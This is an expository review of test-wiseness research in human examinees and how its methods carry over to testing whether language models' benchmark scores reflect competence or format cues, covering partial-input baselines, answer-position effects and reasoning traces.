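# Whether pretraining builds competence or shortcuts tied to the test format

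## Background: test-taking skill, pretraining and what counts as competence

Test-wiseness is the ability to raise a test score by using features of the test's form or setting rather than knowledge of its subject. Educational researchers have measured it in people since the 1960s. A similar concern applies to tests of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A high score may reflect the skill named in the test's title, or rules that work only on questions constructed in a certain way. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items for comparing models, and found that 40.0% used multiple choice for at least some items and 18.5% used only multiple choice.

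### Right answers without knowledge

A quiz in invented words shows test-taking skill in isolation. The second item of Missouri State University's *Pop Quiz* begins "Trassig is true when" and offers four endings. Option D, "the begul", has no verb, so it cannot finish the sentence. Option A, "the lusps trasses the vom", seems to put a singular verb after a plural noun. That leaves C, "dissles lisk easily", and B, "the viskal falms, if the viscal is donwil or zortil". B is more than three times as long as C and includes a qualification, and test writers tend to word the correct answer most carefully. A test-taker can therefore pick B as the best choice without knowing what trassig is. Item 4 also gives away the answer to item 7, which asks what goes with the "ignu", by linking the ignu to the "fribbled breg".

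Real examinations contain the same cues. An item-writing guide for medical examiners, hosted by UCNS, a certifying body for neurologists, warns against a question on where local anesthetics work best. Each of its five options pairs a chemical form with a side of the nerve membrane, and an examinee can find the correct answer just by counting. "Inside" appears three times and "outside" twice, so the examinee drops "outside". "Anionic" appears only once, so the examinee drops that too. Two options remain, and since three of the original five involve an electric charge, the examinee picks the charged one, which is correct.

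The most quoted definition of test-wiseness comes from Millman, Bishop and Ebel in 1965. As Yang reports in *Effects of Test-Wiseness upon Performance on the Test of English* (2000), they defined it as "a subject's capacity to utilize characteristics and formats of the test", or of the testing situation, to get a high score, and called it "logically independent" of knowledge of the subject matter. Their taxonomy has six groups of strategies. Four work on almost any test, while the other two, intent consideration and cue use, depend on who wrote the test and why.

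| Strategy | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Time use | Skip items that resist a quick response and come back to them | Avoids losing marks |
| Error avoidance | Read the directions closely and check all answers | Avoids losing marks |
| Guessing | Always guess if only right answers count | Gains marks beyond knowledge |
| Deductive reasoning | Drop the options one knows to be wrong and choose among the rest | Gains marks beyond knowledge |
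| Intent consideration | Answer at the level of sophistication the test's author expects | Avoids losing marks |
| Cue use | Notice that this author makes the right answer longer, or puts it in the middle | Gains marks beyond knowledge |

The claim that test-wiseness is independent of knowledge has held up less well than the rest. An examinee must know enough to recognize an absurd option before ruling it out, and Tomkowicz and Rogers (2005), in *The Use of One-, Two-, and Three-Parameter and Nominal Item Response Scoring*, say the advantage goes to people who combine cue strategies with partial knowledge. In the model Yang adopts from Rogers and Bateson, the examinee first tries to answer from knowledge. If that fails, a test-wise examinee tries the strategies they know one by one, together with any partial knowledge, until one matches a cue in the item. If none does, the examinee rules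 out what looks wrong and guesses among the rest. The nonsense quiz is therefore an extreme case. On most real items, examinees use knowledge and cues together, so an experiment has to separate their effects.

Measurement theory's broader term for this problem is construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores caused by something other than the construct, the quality a test is meant to measure. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick divided it into two kinds. Construct-irrelevant easiness arises when stray clues in the format let some people answer correctly for the wrong reason. Construct-irrelevant difficulty arises when an extra demand, such as hard reading in a science test, makes a score understate what the person knows. An AI model's score may likewise overstate its ability because the format contains cues, or understate it because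 the format is unfamiliar.

What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick conceded that this is "tricky and contentious". Ruling out unlikely diagnoses is a trick on a test of factual recall but part of the skill being measured on a test of clinical judgment. Benchmark designers often leave the construct unsettled. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the papers they reviewed defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, and that 47.8% of those definitions were contested.

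### What pretraining is

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model and the one that uses the most text. Engineers cut a huge body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then looks at the token that did come next and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token a little more probable. For a text of T tokens, the quantity that training drives down is

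L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive.

This prediction task is the model's pretraining objective. Chatbots usually use next-token prediction. Another objective is masked-word prediction, which Google used for its BERT model in 2018. The program blanks out some of the tokens, and the model fills them in from the words on both sides. Neither task needs a person to label anything, and neither involves tests or specified skills, so any ability that appears has to come from getting better at guessing missing text.

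Pretraining text does include tests, however. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) searched the web for benchmark items and found 47% of those in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Those pages may not be in a given model's training data, but if they are, the benchmark is contaminated, meaning the model has already been trained on its items. Even without those exact items, training data drawn from the web will include many exams, which reflect the habits of the people who write them.

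A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with another question, since lists of questions are common on web pages. Before release, developers usually train it further on sample conversations so that it follows instructions, train it toward responses that people prefer, and reward it for solving problems with checkable answers, often after long written reasoning. All of these stages can change test scores, so a released chatbot's score is weak evidence about pretraining alone. A real skill or a habit of exploiting answer options could have come from any stage.

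### How a base model takes a multiple-choice test

A base model does not reliably follow the instruction "choose one", so evaluators read its answer from its probabilities. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such evaluations, explains the two main methods using a school question about whether the Earth's core is mostly basalt, iron, magma or quartz.

With lettered options, the prompt shows the question, the four materials labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". The evaluator checks which letter the model assigns the highest probability as the next token. The model needs to know about the Earth's core and to have learned the convention that a letter stands for the text beside it. Evaluators usually put a few solved examples in the prompt to convey this convention. Gu and colleagues use five and balance the correct answers across the letters, because a set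 with four As and one B might teach the model to favour A.

Cloze scoring doesn't use answer letters or show the model a list of options. The evaluator puts each option in turn after "Answer:", computes the probability the model assigns to it as a continuation, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. This is much closer to what the model did in pretraining, but it tends to penalize long answers, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If one option is a single token with probability 0.02 and another has three tokens with probability 0.25 each, the longer option's probability is about 0.016, so the shorter one is chosen. If the evaluator instead averages log-probability per token, the longer option scores −1.39 and the shorter one −3.91, so the longer one is chosen.

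Evaluators may divide an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens or characters, or compare the answer's probability after the question with its probability after "Answer:" alone. The last method helps with odd phrasings, since "Whirlpool bath" is rarer than "Bathtub" whatever the question. Every correction favors some answers over others. For example, Gu and colleagues noticed that on yes-or-no questions, dividing by characters slightly raised some models' scores by accident, because "yes" has one more letter than "no". Cloze scoring also cannot properly score options such as "none of the above", which only make sense beside the others.

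### Correcting for guessing

Chance level on items with k options is 1/k, so 40% correct means something different with two options than with ten. The usual adjustment starts from a simple picture of the test-taker, who knows a share p of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. The expected accuracy is then A = p + (1 − p)/k, and solving for p gives

p = (kA − 1)/(k − 1)

A test-taker who gets 40% on four-option questions has a corrected score of (4 × 0.40 − 1)/3 = 0.20, a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score. The older form of the rule, which Frary explains in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (1988), subtracts the number wrong divided by k − 1 from the number right. On 100 items that gives 40 − 60/3 = 20, the same result.

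The 0.20 means "knows 20% of the answers" only if the assumption about how the test-taker answers is correct. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called that assumption "usually totally implausible". An examinee who knows none of the answers but can rule out one option on 60% of the items, and two on the other 40%, will also average 40%. A rule such as "take the longest option" will get the same score if it is right on 40% of the items.

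The correction for guessing can do little against a cue in the answer key. DeVore, Stewart and Stewart (2016), in *Examining the effects of testwiseness in conceptual physics evaluations*, tallied the answer key of the Force Concept Inventory, a widely used physics test with 30 items of five options each. B is the right answer to ten items. Someone who knows no physics can therefore score 33% by marking B throughout, and the formula only reduces this to 0.17.

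The correction also doesn't change the ranking if nobody leaves an item blank, because it rescales every score in the same way. AI benchmarks mostly report plain accuracy, so models have no reason to leave blanks. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) let 31 models abstain and deducted 1/(k − 1) of a point for each wrong answer on a k-option item, which makes a blind guess worth zero on average. The rankings stayed close to those from plain accuracy. The correction is useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options, but it shouldn't be relied on for more than that.

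### Defining shortcut and competence so that they can fail a test

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on a set of items by using a feature the target skill does not depend on, and that fails when the feature changes. Changing the feature therefore tests for a shortcut. If a model picks B in the trassig item because B is long, trimming B and padding C should change its choice, and if the choice stays the same, length was not the reason.

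Competence is an ability that yields correct performance across formats and on new tasks that need the same skill. Accuracy based on competence should survive a change of wording or layout, unlike accuracy that depends on shortcuts. Both are matters of degree. A model can know half of a subject and use cues for some of the rest, in which case the sensible question is how much knowledge and cues each contribute to the score.

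Agreement between tests is one kind of evidence for competence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's capability as a construct that can't be measured directly. If several mathematics benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together, and the pattern of scores should also distinguish that ability from others. But two multiple-choice tests with similarly written questions may agree because the same cue helps a model on both, so agreement is stronger evidence when the formats differ.

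Some cases are borderline. Balepur and colleagues describe an item with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that sees only these options could pick the soda can because it is the only drink. It could also infer that the missing question was probably about recycling and answer that. Balepur and colleagues count the first as a harmful shortcut and the second as mostly benign, since the model ends up answering the intended question. That seems right as far as knowledge of recycling goes. But the options still supply information that should come from the question, so the item is easier than its writer meant it to be.

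### Two questions that look like one

A model can lower its prediction loss a little through a shortcut, such as learning that "York" often follows "New", without any grasp of geography. The training objective and the data determine how much such shortcuts can lower the loss and whether training pushes the model beyond them. To find out, researchers have to vary the objective or the data, or probe what the model learned.

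Whether a shortcut can pass an evaluation depends on the test. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) cites a result by Turner and Kurzeja in which a decision tree, a short chain of simple rules, scored almost 80% on TruthfulQA without reading the questions. The tree had no pretraining. Its score shows that the benchmark is flawed, but it doesn't show what any language model learned, even one that scores 80% on the same items.

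A flawed test can also make a good model look weak. Gu and colleagues followed OLMo-7B-0424, which stayed at chance on lettered questions until about 400 billion tokens into training, although cloze scoring had already detected knowledge of the subjects. Someone who looked only at the lettered score would have concluded that pretraining had taught the model nothing. A weak model can also fail a sound test, in which case the problem is the model or its training.

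The two questions can still have the same answer. Suppose that in exams on the web the longest option is right more often than chance. A model that learns this will predict those pages better, as it is trained to do, and will also score better on benchmarks written by people who tend to make the right option the longest. In that case, pretraining has taught a shortcut tied to the test format. It may have taught the subject as well, and we can't tell from the benchmark score alone how much each contributed.

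## What experiments with human examinees found

Most experiments on people try to separate knowledge from cue use by removing one of them, and knowledge is the easier one to remove.

### Tests on subjects the examinees don't know

In 1964 Gibb built a test to measure only how well examinees use cues in the questions, and later researchers have used a similar method. Willing explains in *Discrete-Option Multiple-Choice* (2013) that the questions must be so hard that examinees rarely know the answers, and that each must contain a cue a clever reader could use. The number of right answers then measures test-wiseness.

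*Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) describes two such 24-question tests, each with four questions for each of six cues, including a long correct option and an answer given away by another item. Thirty-nine new medical students averaged 64.1% on one test and 65.7% on the other, while blind guessing would give 25% on four-option questions. Students who did well on one test tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68, so the scores reflect a skill and not just luck.

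A high score could still mean that the students knew more than the test's author expected. Willing dealt with this by writing two versions of a test. In one version, the correct option in each of 24 questions was wordier than the others, less sweeping, the direct opposite of another option or, when the options were numbers, the one in the middle. The other version had the same questions without these cues. Willing randomly assigned 181 psychology students to the version without cues, the cued version, or the cued version with an explanation of the cues. Students scored higher with the cues. Knowledge of the subject would have helped on both versions, so the difference in scores measures the effect of the cues.

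Unlike real exams, these tests have a cue in every question. Royal and Hedgpeth (2013), in *Investigating Guessing Strategies and Their Success Rates on Items of Varying Difficulty Levels*, used 63 questions from a medical school's real exams. Fourteen staff members in the school's education office, none with training in medicine or science, answered the questions and reported how they had chosen each answer. Nearly half of their answers were blind guesses, and about 24% of those were right. When they used cues or partial knowledge, they were right 45% to 49% of the time. On questions that medical students find easy, guesses from cues did slightly better than guesses from partial knowledge, so some of those questions may be easy because they contain cues to the answer.

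Fourteen people is a small sample, and people may not know how they reached an answer. Roberson (2020), in *Test-wiseness and background knowledge*, asked participants about introductory psychology and found that those who said they had learned the material were no more accurate than those who said they had guessed. Participants averaged 40.75% when they saw the usual four options and 42.2% when they saw only one. Roberson put chance at 25%. If their advantage over chance had come from comparing options, it should have shrunk when they saw only one. It probably came mostly from background knowledge or from the wording of individual options.

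### Reading questions without the passage

In a reading test, researchers can remove the passage, which contains the information examinees need. Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990), in *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, gave 197 college students reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and left out the passages for some of them. This is a partial-input test, one with an essential part missing. Without the passages, students still scored well above chance. Students with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and questions that were hard with the passages tended to be hard without them. Katz and colleagues concluded that the task substantially measures things other than reading comprehension. After the SAT was revised in 1994, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* repeated the experiment on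 two forms of the new test. Students again did much better than chance, and an item analysis classed more than 60% of the questions as flawed.

Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave verbally able students in eight secondary schools the new questions without the passages, then asked about their strategies. The most common strategies, which also worked best, were to choose answers that fitted the other questions and to piece together the main theme of the missing passage from the whole set. Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, gives the number of students as 350 and compares them with 10,000 others who had the passages. The largest gap on any question was 21 percentage points. That's small when one group hasn't seen the text, but the 350 may have been stronger readers, in which case the comparison understates how much the passage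 helps.

Freedle and Kostin defended the SAT. In 1994 they tried to predict the difficulty of reading questions from 46 passage features and 19 question features. According to *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, a reply from Katz's side, they found that passage features explained much of the variation, sometimes more than half, and question features explained little. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, added that students who can't see the passage guess better when they have more questions about it, because they can combine information from those questions. With more questions, performance without the passage also predicts performance with it better. Freedle and Kostin argued that examinees look for a coherent theme whether or not they have the passage, and that the test is therefore probably valid.

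Both sides accept that students can score above chance without the passage, but they disagree about what this implies for students who have it. Piecing together a theme from scattered questions seems closer to reading than picking the longest option, but a student who can do it gets credit for understanding a text they haven't read. The correlation with verbal SAT scores doesn't resolve this disagreement, since general verbal ability would produce it on either view. Showing each question without the others would be a more useful test. Students could then no longer rebuild the theme from the set, so any remaining advantage would have to come from the single question or from what they already knew.

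### Comparing susceptible and safe items in a real exam

Yang studied how common cues are in a working exam, which experiments that remove knowledge or the passage don't measure. The exam was a practice version of the TOEFL, a test of English for foreign university applicants. Two judges marked the questions that seemed open to test-wiseness, and Yang counted a question as susceptible only if the answers of 390 Chinese candidates supported the judges. Between 48% and 64% of the listening and reading questions were susceptible, and the candidates scored significantly higher on these than on the others.

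Yang also asked 40 of the candidates to think aloud while answering. The 23 whom a separate test had identified as test-wise did better than the other 17 on the susceptible questions. They searched for cues more persistently and reasoned more logically, but they also knew more.

Tomkowicz and Rogers used the same design on two school-leaving exams in Alberta, Canada. Panels of current and former teachers learned to recognize the cues, sorted the questions separately, and then discussed them until they agreed. The most common cue was an absurd option, one that most examinees know to be wrong. In samples of 4,000 students per exam, the average chemistry score was 75% on the 14 questions with absurd options and 65% on the 21 questions with no cues. In social studies, it was 68% on the 23 questions with absurd options and 64% on the 35 with no cues. The two sets of questions covered similar topics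 and required similar levels of thinking.

These gaps are weaker evidence than they seem. In both studies, answer statistics helped decide which questions counted as susceptible. An option that hardly anyone chooses is probably absurd, but easy questions also tend to have such options, so the method partly guarantees higher scores on susceptible questions. Susceptible questions may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to cues. Willing's twin tests avoid both problems by comparing the same question with and without its cue.

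### The position of the right answer

*Guess Where* (Attali and Bar-Hillel, 2001) found that people placing the correct answer in a single question and people guessing at it both preferred middle positions to end positions, by up to three or four to one. This preference is much weaker on real tests, where about 55% of wrong answers on four-option questions fall on the two middle options, but it still affects scores. Questions with the correct answer in the middle were easier and were worse at separating strong examinees from weak ones. *Position of Correct Option and Distractors Impacts Responses to Multiple-Choice Items* (Lions, Dartnell and colleagues, 2023) still calls the effect of position debated, perhaps because few experiments have used large samples in real exams.

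Test publishers counter the writers' habit by balancing the answer key, so that each letter is correct about equally often. Bar-Hillel and Attali (2002), in *Seek Whence*, inferred this practice from ten published SATs containing 1,280 questions in total. The same letter was never correct more than three times in a row, whereas a random key would have had about seven runs longer than that.

Balancing the answer key creates another cue. Suppose a section has 25 questions with five options each, and each letter is correct exactly five times. A student is sure of 20 answers: five A, five B, four C, four D and two E. Three of the five remaining answers must be E, so marking E for all five gets three right, while blind guessing would average one.

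Real answer keys are only roughly balanced, so the gain is smaller. Bar-Hillel and Attali simulated 10,000 test-takers at each of nine levels of knowledge, who answered the questions they knew and marked their least-used letter on all the others. This added 10 to 16 points to the verbal SAT score compared with random guessing. No real students took part, so the figure is only a potential gain.

Examinees taking a real test seem to make little use of the previous answer's letter when choosing the next. On an Israeli university entrance exam, 551 of the weakest candidates changed letters between one question and the next 78% of the time, compared with 75% expected by chance and 82% in the answer key. When Bar-Hillel and Attali rearranged two sections so that the first seven correct answers were all B, candidates didn't become reluctant to choose B. But in a guessing task, where 141 students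 saw the previous answer's letter and a new question with its answer options left blank, only 12 (9%) repeated the letter, compared with 25% expected by chance. A strong bias against repeating a letter can therefore almost disappear when people have real content to think about.

The Israeli testing institute switched to random keys in 1999. Against a random key, no strategy based on position can do better than chance.

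### Planting cues in a physics test

DeVore and colleagues first examined whether students avoid two kinds of wrong answer, "none of the above" and zero. If the four wrong options in a five-option question were equally tempting, each should attract 25% of the wrong answers. Among students who took the Force Concept Inventory before their course, "none of the above" attracted 5.8% and zero attracted 4.5%. Students avoided zero much less on a test of electricity and magnetism. At one university, zero attracted 23.0% of the wrong answers after the course, but the instructor there had explicitly discussed the habit in lectures.

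Students may avoid these options for reasons other than test-wiseness. Physics test writers base wrong options on common misconceptions, and "none of the above" usually doesn't match one. DeVore and colleagues checked this with two semesters of data in which students marked whether they were sure or guessing. On the Force Concept Inventory before the course, "none of the above" made up 3.6% of the wrong answers that students were sure of and 8.5% of those they guessed. Misconceptions seem to explain part of the avoidance, but the option's share of guessed wrong answers was still far below 25%.

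The effect on total scores was small. DeVore and colleagues estimated that avoiding the two kinds of option added 0.58 and 0.55 percentage points to the average Force Concept Inventory score, and even less on the electricity test. Only four of the 30 questions on the Force Concept Inventory offer "none of the above", and four offer zero. These options are much more common on the electricity test, where 12 of the 32 questions offer "none of the above" and 16 offer zero, but students avoided zero less there. The estimates account for the marks students lose by avoiding such an option when it is correct.

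They then planted cues in the Force Concept Inventory. At the end of their courses, 475 students took one of three versions: the original, one meant to help test-wise students, or one meant to mislead them. Each change affected three to six questions. "Paired" options in the table have similar grammar and either similar or opposite meanings.

| Change | Intended effect | Difference from the original, in percentage points |
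|---|---|---|
| Correct answer moved from A or E to C | Higher score | +1.9 |
| Correct answer moved from A or E to B or D | Higher score | +2.2 |
| Paired wrong options moved apart | Higher score | +1.3 |
| Wrong option added to pair with the correct answer | Higher score | −3.7 |
| Correct answer moved from the middle to A | Lower score | +5.7 |
| Correct answer moved from the middle to E | Lower score | +3.1 |
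| Wrong option moved away from the correct answer it pairs with | Lower score | +2.5 |
| Wrong option added to pair with a popular wrong answer | Lower score | +0.4 |

Scores were higher with all four changes that were meant to lower them. DeVore and colleagues concluded that these cues have weak effects after instruction, when students know much of the material.

That seems right for these cues, but the experiment had too few students and questions to rule out modest effects. About 160 students took each version, and by a rough calculation the standard error of each difference is about three points, so most of the differences in the table could be noise. DeVore and colleagues also didn't plant the cues that Willing used most directly against naive examinees, such as a longer or less sweeping correct option. And nobody took the modified versions before the course, so we can't tell from the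 experiment whether instruction weakened the cues.

### Why partial knowledge makes the split hard

Several studies that Tomkowicz and Rogers cite, including one by Rogers and Yang in 1996, provide evidence that cues help examinees most when combined with partial knowledge.

Suppose two of a question's four options are opposites, and one of them is correct. A student who knows the trick of choosing between opposites, but doesn't know the subject, is right 50% of the time. A student who doesn't know the trick, but knows enough to rule out the wrong opposite, guesses among the other three options and is right 33% of the time. A student who knows the trick and can rule out the wrong opposite is right every time.

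The trick raises accuracy from 25% to 50% for the student who knows nothing about the subject, and from 33% to 100% for the student with partial knowledge. It adds nothing for a student who already knows the answer. Because the value of a cue depends on what the examinee knows, the share of a score that comes from cues also varies from one examinee to another.

Test-takers with middling knowledge also gained the most in Bar-Hillel and Attali's simulation, but for a different reason. Guessing the least-used letter on questions they couldn't answer raised scores by the equivalent of 1.2 questions for test-takers who knew 10% of the answers, 2.7 for those who knew half, and 1.2 for those who knew 90%. People who know more can predict the answer key better, but they have fewer questions left to guess.

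Willing's experiments used a published test for practicing doctors in which eight of the ten questions contained cues. In two experiments, with 48 and 86 participants, people without medical training scored at chance on the two questions without cues, so they had little else to rely on. In a third, 106 medical students and doctors scored higher overall and depended less on the cues. An experiment on beginners therefore gives a poor estimate of how much cues help experts, and vice versa. Yang's interviews have a related problem. The test-wise students also knew more, so test-wiseness can't account for all of their advantage on susceptible questions.

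### Remedies

One remedy is to write better questions, and textbooks offer many rules for doing so. However, DeVore and colleagues note that Haladyna and Downing found no research behind nearly half of the 43 rules they examined. Some rules may do harm. For example, the standard recommendation to balance the answer key allows examinees to benefit from guessing the least-used letter.

Question writers also break the rules that make sense. Willing cites a survey by Brozo, Schmelzer and Spires that found a usable cue in about 44% of 1,220 questions from 43 American college exams. On those questions, using the cue almost tripled the chance of a right answer compared with random guessing. The doctors' test in Willing's experiments came from a German medical journal. Readers needed seven right answers out of ten to earn training credit, and they could have got eight from cues alone. Of the nearly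 24,000 doctors who took the test, 83.3% got everything right, though many presumably knew the material.

A different approach is to stop examinees from comparing the options. In a format that Foster and Miller introduced in 2009, a computer shows the options one at a time in random order, and the examinee accepts or rejects each. The question ends as soon as the examinee accepts an option or rejects the correct one. In Willing's experiment with twin tests, cues raised scores much less in this format than in the usual one. They still helped somewhat, perhaps because examinees who reject several options eventually see most of the list. The format also made questions harder in general, which could have lowered scores on the cued test by itself, so Willing needed the clean twin to show that cue use had fallen.

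Showing answer options one at a time creates an order effect. Among 4,490 people who took a political knowledge test, questions in this format were harder when the correct answer came late or when the most tempting wrong answer came before it. The ordinary format had the same effects, but they were small. Reliability and validity were about the same in both formats. If cue use had been badly distorting the scores, removing it should have improved validity, but Willing had built the test carefully, so there may not have been much cue use to remove.

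Testers could also coach everyone so that nobody has an advantage in test-wiseness, but there is little evidence for this. Bar-Hillel and Attali report that the gain from their strategy is about 50% larger than the estimated effect of coaching on verbal SAT scores, which would put coaching at roughly 7 to 11 points. SAT courses teach vocabulary and reading as well as tricks, so this isn't an estimate of test-wiseness training. Equal coaching would also help some people more than others, since tricks are more useful to someone with partial knowledge. And people who don't know the answer to a flawed question would still get marks for it.

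### Designs that can be carried over to models

Some of these experiments are easier to run on AI models than on people. A person who has seen the clean version of a question will remember it when the cued version comes up, so Willing needed separate groups. A model can answer both versions in separate sessions with no memory of the first. The following designs carry over:

- Write questions about invented subjects, with and without a cue. Obscure real subjects are good enough for testing people, but a model may have read about them in training.
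- Remove the passage or the question, and compare the score with chance. Testing questions both singly and in sets shows how much the model infers from neighboring questions.
- Sort an existing test into susceptible and safe questions before looking at any model's answers. If one model has a much larger gap between the two sets than another, that is better evidence of cue use than a gap in a single model, because the susceptible questions may simply be easier.
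- Move the correct answer, or change the length of the options, and count how many choices change. This should include real questions, since a position bias in bare guessing may not carry over to them.
- Show the options one at a time, in several orders, and include a clean version of each question to account for the change in difficulty.
- Give every model the same practice before comparing them, as a counterpart to coaching everyone.
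- Repeat the comparison with subjects that the model knows badly, partly and well, because a cue that is useless at one level of knowledge can be decisive at another.

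## Testing with part of the question removed

In the SAT experiments, students answered reading questions without seeing the passage. Researchers test AI models in the same way, in four steps:

1. Choose a part of the item that a test-taker should need, such as the question, the passage or the image, and delete it from every item.
2. Give the model what remains and score its answers as usual.
3. Compare its accuracy with chance level or, if one answer is right more often than the others, with the score from always giving that answer.
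4. Compare its accuracy with its score on the complete items.

If the model beats the baseline in step 3, the rest of the item contains information about the answer, and this model can use it. The score alone doesn't show whether the model used a slip by the question writer, remembered the item, or made an inference that an expert could reasonably make. A score at the baseline doesn't rule out cues in the item, because another model might find one that this model missed.

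Researchers can train a model on thousands of cut-down items to see whether the dataset contains patterns that a model could learn. They can also give the cut-down items to a model that has already been trained, to see what it can already do with them.

### Judging two sentences from one

The training version became well known through natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. For example, if the premise describes a girl walking an ox through a green field, the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert is false, but a reader couldn't know that without the premise.

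In 2018, Poliak and colleagues and Gururangan and colleagues trained models that did well from the hypothesis alone. Srikanth and Rudinger report in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) that Poliak and colleagues' model scored 35 percentage points higher than always choosing the most common answer on SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs. Srikanth and Rudinger's own hypothesis-only model reached 70%, compared with 91% for a model that read both sentences.

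The cause is probably how SNLI's creators collected the data. They showed crowd workers a premise and asked for a hypothesis for each of the three labels. If many workers make a sentence false by writing "nobody" or "never", those words will predict the label whatever the premise is.

### Picking an answer from the options alone

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) applied the test to large language models answering multiple-choice questions. They gave four open models the answer choices without the questions and put only 5 to 25 solved examples in the prompt. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common letter. The largest margin, 33 points, came on HellaSwag, which asks how a short description continues. People wrote its correct endings and a language model wrote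 the wrong ones, so style alone may separate them.

They then tested three explanations, starting with memory. They showed each question with four copies of the right answer, with blank options, or with no options, so that only a model that remembered the letter could beat the baseline. Accuracy rose above the baseline only once, and only slightly. This rules out memory of the exact item, but a model that had seen the options in a different order could remember the answer and still fail this check.

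The second was that some options look right on their own. Balepur and colleagues showed models the options one at a time and asked whether each was correct. On ARC, a set of school science questions, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, the models did worse than when they saw all the options together. They must have been comparing options, unlike Roberson's human participants, who did no worse with one option than with four.

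The third possible explanation was that models work out the missing question. To test this, each model wrote a question to fit the options, then answered it. On ARC and MMLU, this was about as accurate as answering from the options directly, and replacing the model's question with a random one lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases. Balepur and colleagues also read 50 ARC items that LLaMA-2 got right by this method. In 43 of them, one of the options could answer the invented question. Of those questions, 42% matched the original in meaning, compared with none in 50 items that the model got wrong.

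People can also pick the right answer without seeing the question if the options are badly written. WGU Labs, which is building an AI system that writes its own tests, gave three-option questions on nursing or teaching to 12 technology students, most of whom knew little about either subject. They averaged 67%, compared with 33% for guessing, and did about as well when the question was missing. One item offered "fixed mindset", "growth mindset" and "reflective practice", and because the first two are opposites, students could tell that the answer was one of them. The sample is very small, but if further tests confirm that hiding the question makes no difference, these items measure almost no knowledge of nursing or teaching.

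### Common options as a cue

If the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, a test-taker who picks the most familiar name will choose Paris. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, tested how often this kind of rule gives the right answer on factual questions from two university courses and a public science dataset. Without using the question, they searched Wikipedia for passages close in meaning to all of an item's options together, matched each passage to the option it most resembled, and picked the option with the most passages.

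This rule scored up to 9.0% above random guessing, so frequency is a real but weak cue. The gain may also reflect how the questions were written rather than how famous the answers are. Question writers often start from the right answer and invent wrong ones around it. When they do, passages on the topic the options share would tend to be closest to the right answer.

Language models can easily use frequency as a cue, because pretraining makes common phrases more probable. Under cloze scoring, a base model might prefer "Paris" whatever the question is, though evaluators can partly correct for this. The 9.0% comes from counting passages and doesn't measure how much any language model relies on frequency.

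### What reasoning models do without the question

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and these traces offer some evidence of how they choose. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. Each model answered with and without seeing the questions, and with and without written reasoning. The prompt instructed the models to use "any strategy necessary".

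Every model did well above chance without the questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, or about 41% after correcting for guessing. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was included, but in only 15 when it wasn't. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer without the question helped only slightly. More reasoning therefore doesn't seem to make models much better at finding the answer from the options alone.

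One of the researchers then read 180 traces that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Qwen3 model wrote for ARC without seeing the question, and sorted them by strategy. The sample included both right and wrong answers. A second researcher labelled 20 of the traces independently and agreed on 93%.

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Recall a fact | "Need energy to survive" stands out as true of all living things |
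| Rule options out | Spiders don't eat grass, so this food chain is wrong |
| Note a pattern | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Guess the question | It probably asks how to get reliable results |
| Use a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number, so pick it |

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger treat only the last strategy as bypassing the test. Models used it less often than the others. On ARC, the odds of a right answer were about half as high when a trace contained a shallow cue. On MMLU, no strategy predicted success or failure.

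Their division favors the models, since ruling out absurd options is a classic test-wiseness strategy. A model can also choose the soda can without any reasoning about recycling, because the other three options share a property that the can lacks.

In some traces, the model guessed at the missing question. When its final answer was right, the guess matched the original question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when the answer was wrong. The obvious interpretation is that the model answered correctly because it had worked out the original question.

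But the model might instead pick an option because of some cue and then write a question that the option would answer. If the option is right, the question will often resemble the original, because both have the same answer and the same alternatives, whereas if the option is wrong, the question will usually be different. We would then see a similar gap between right and wrong answers even though the model never used its guess about the question to choose an option.

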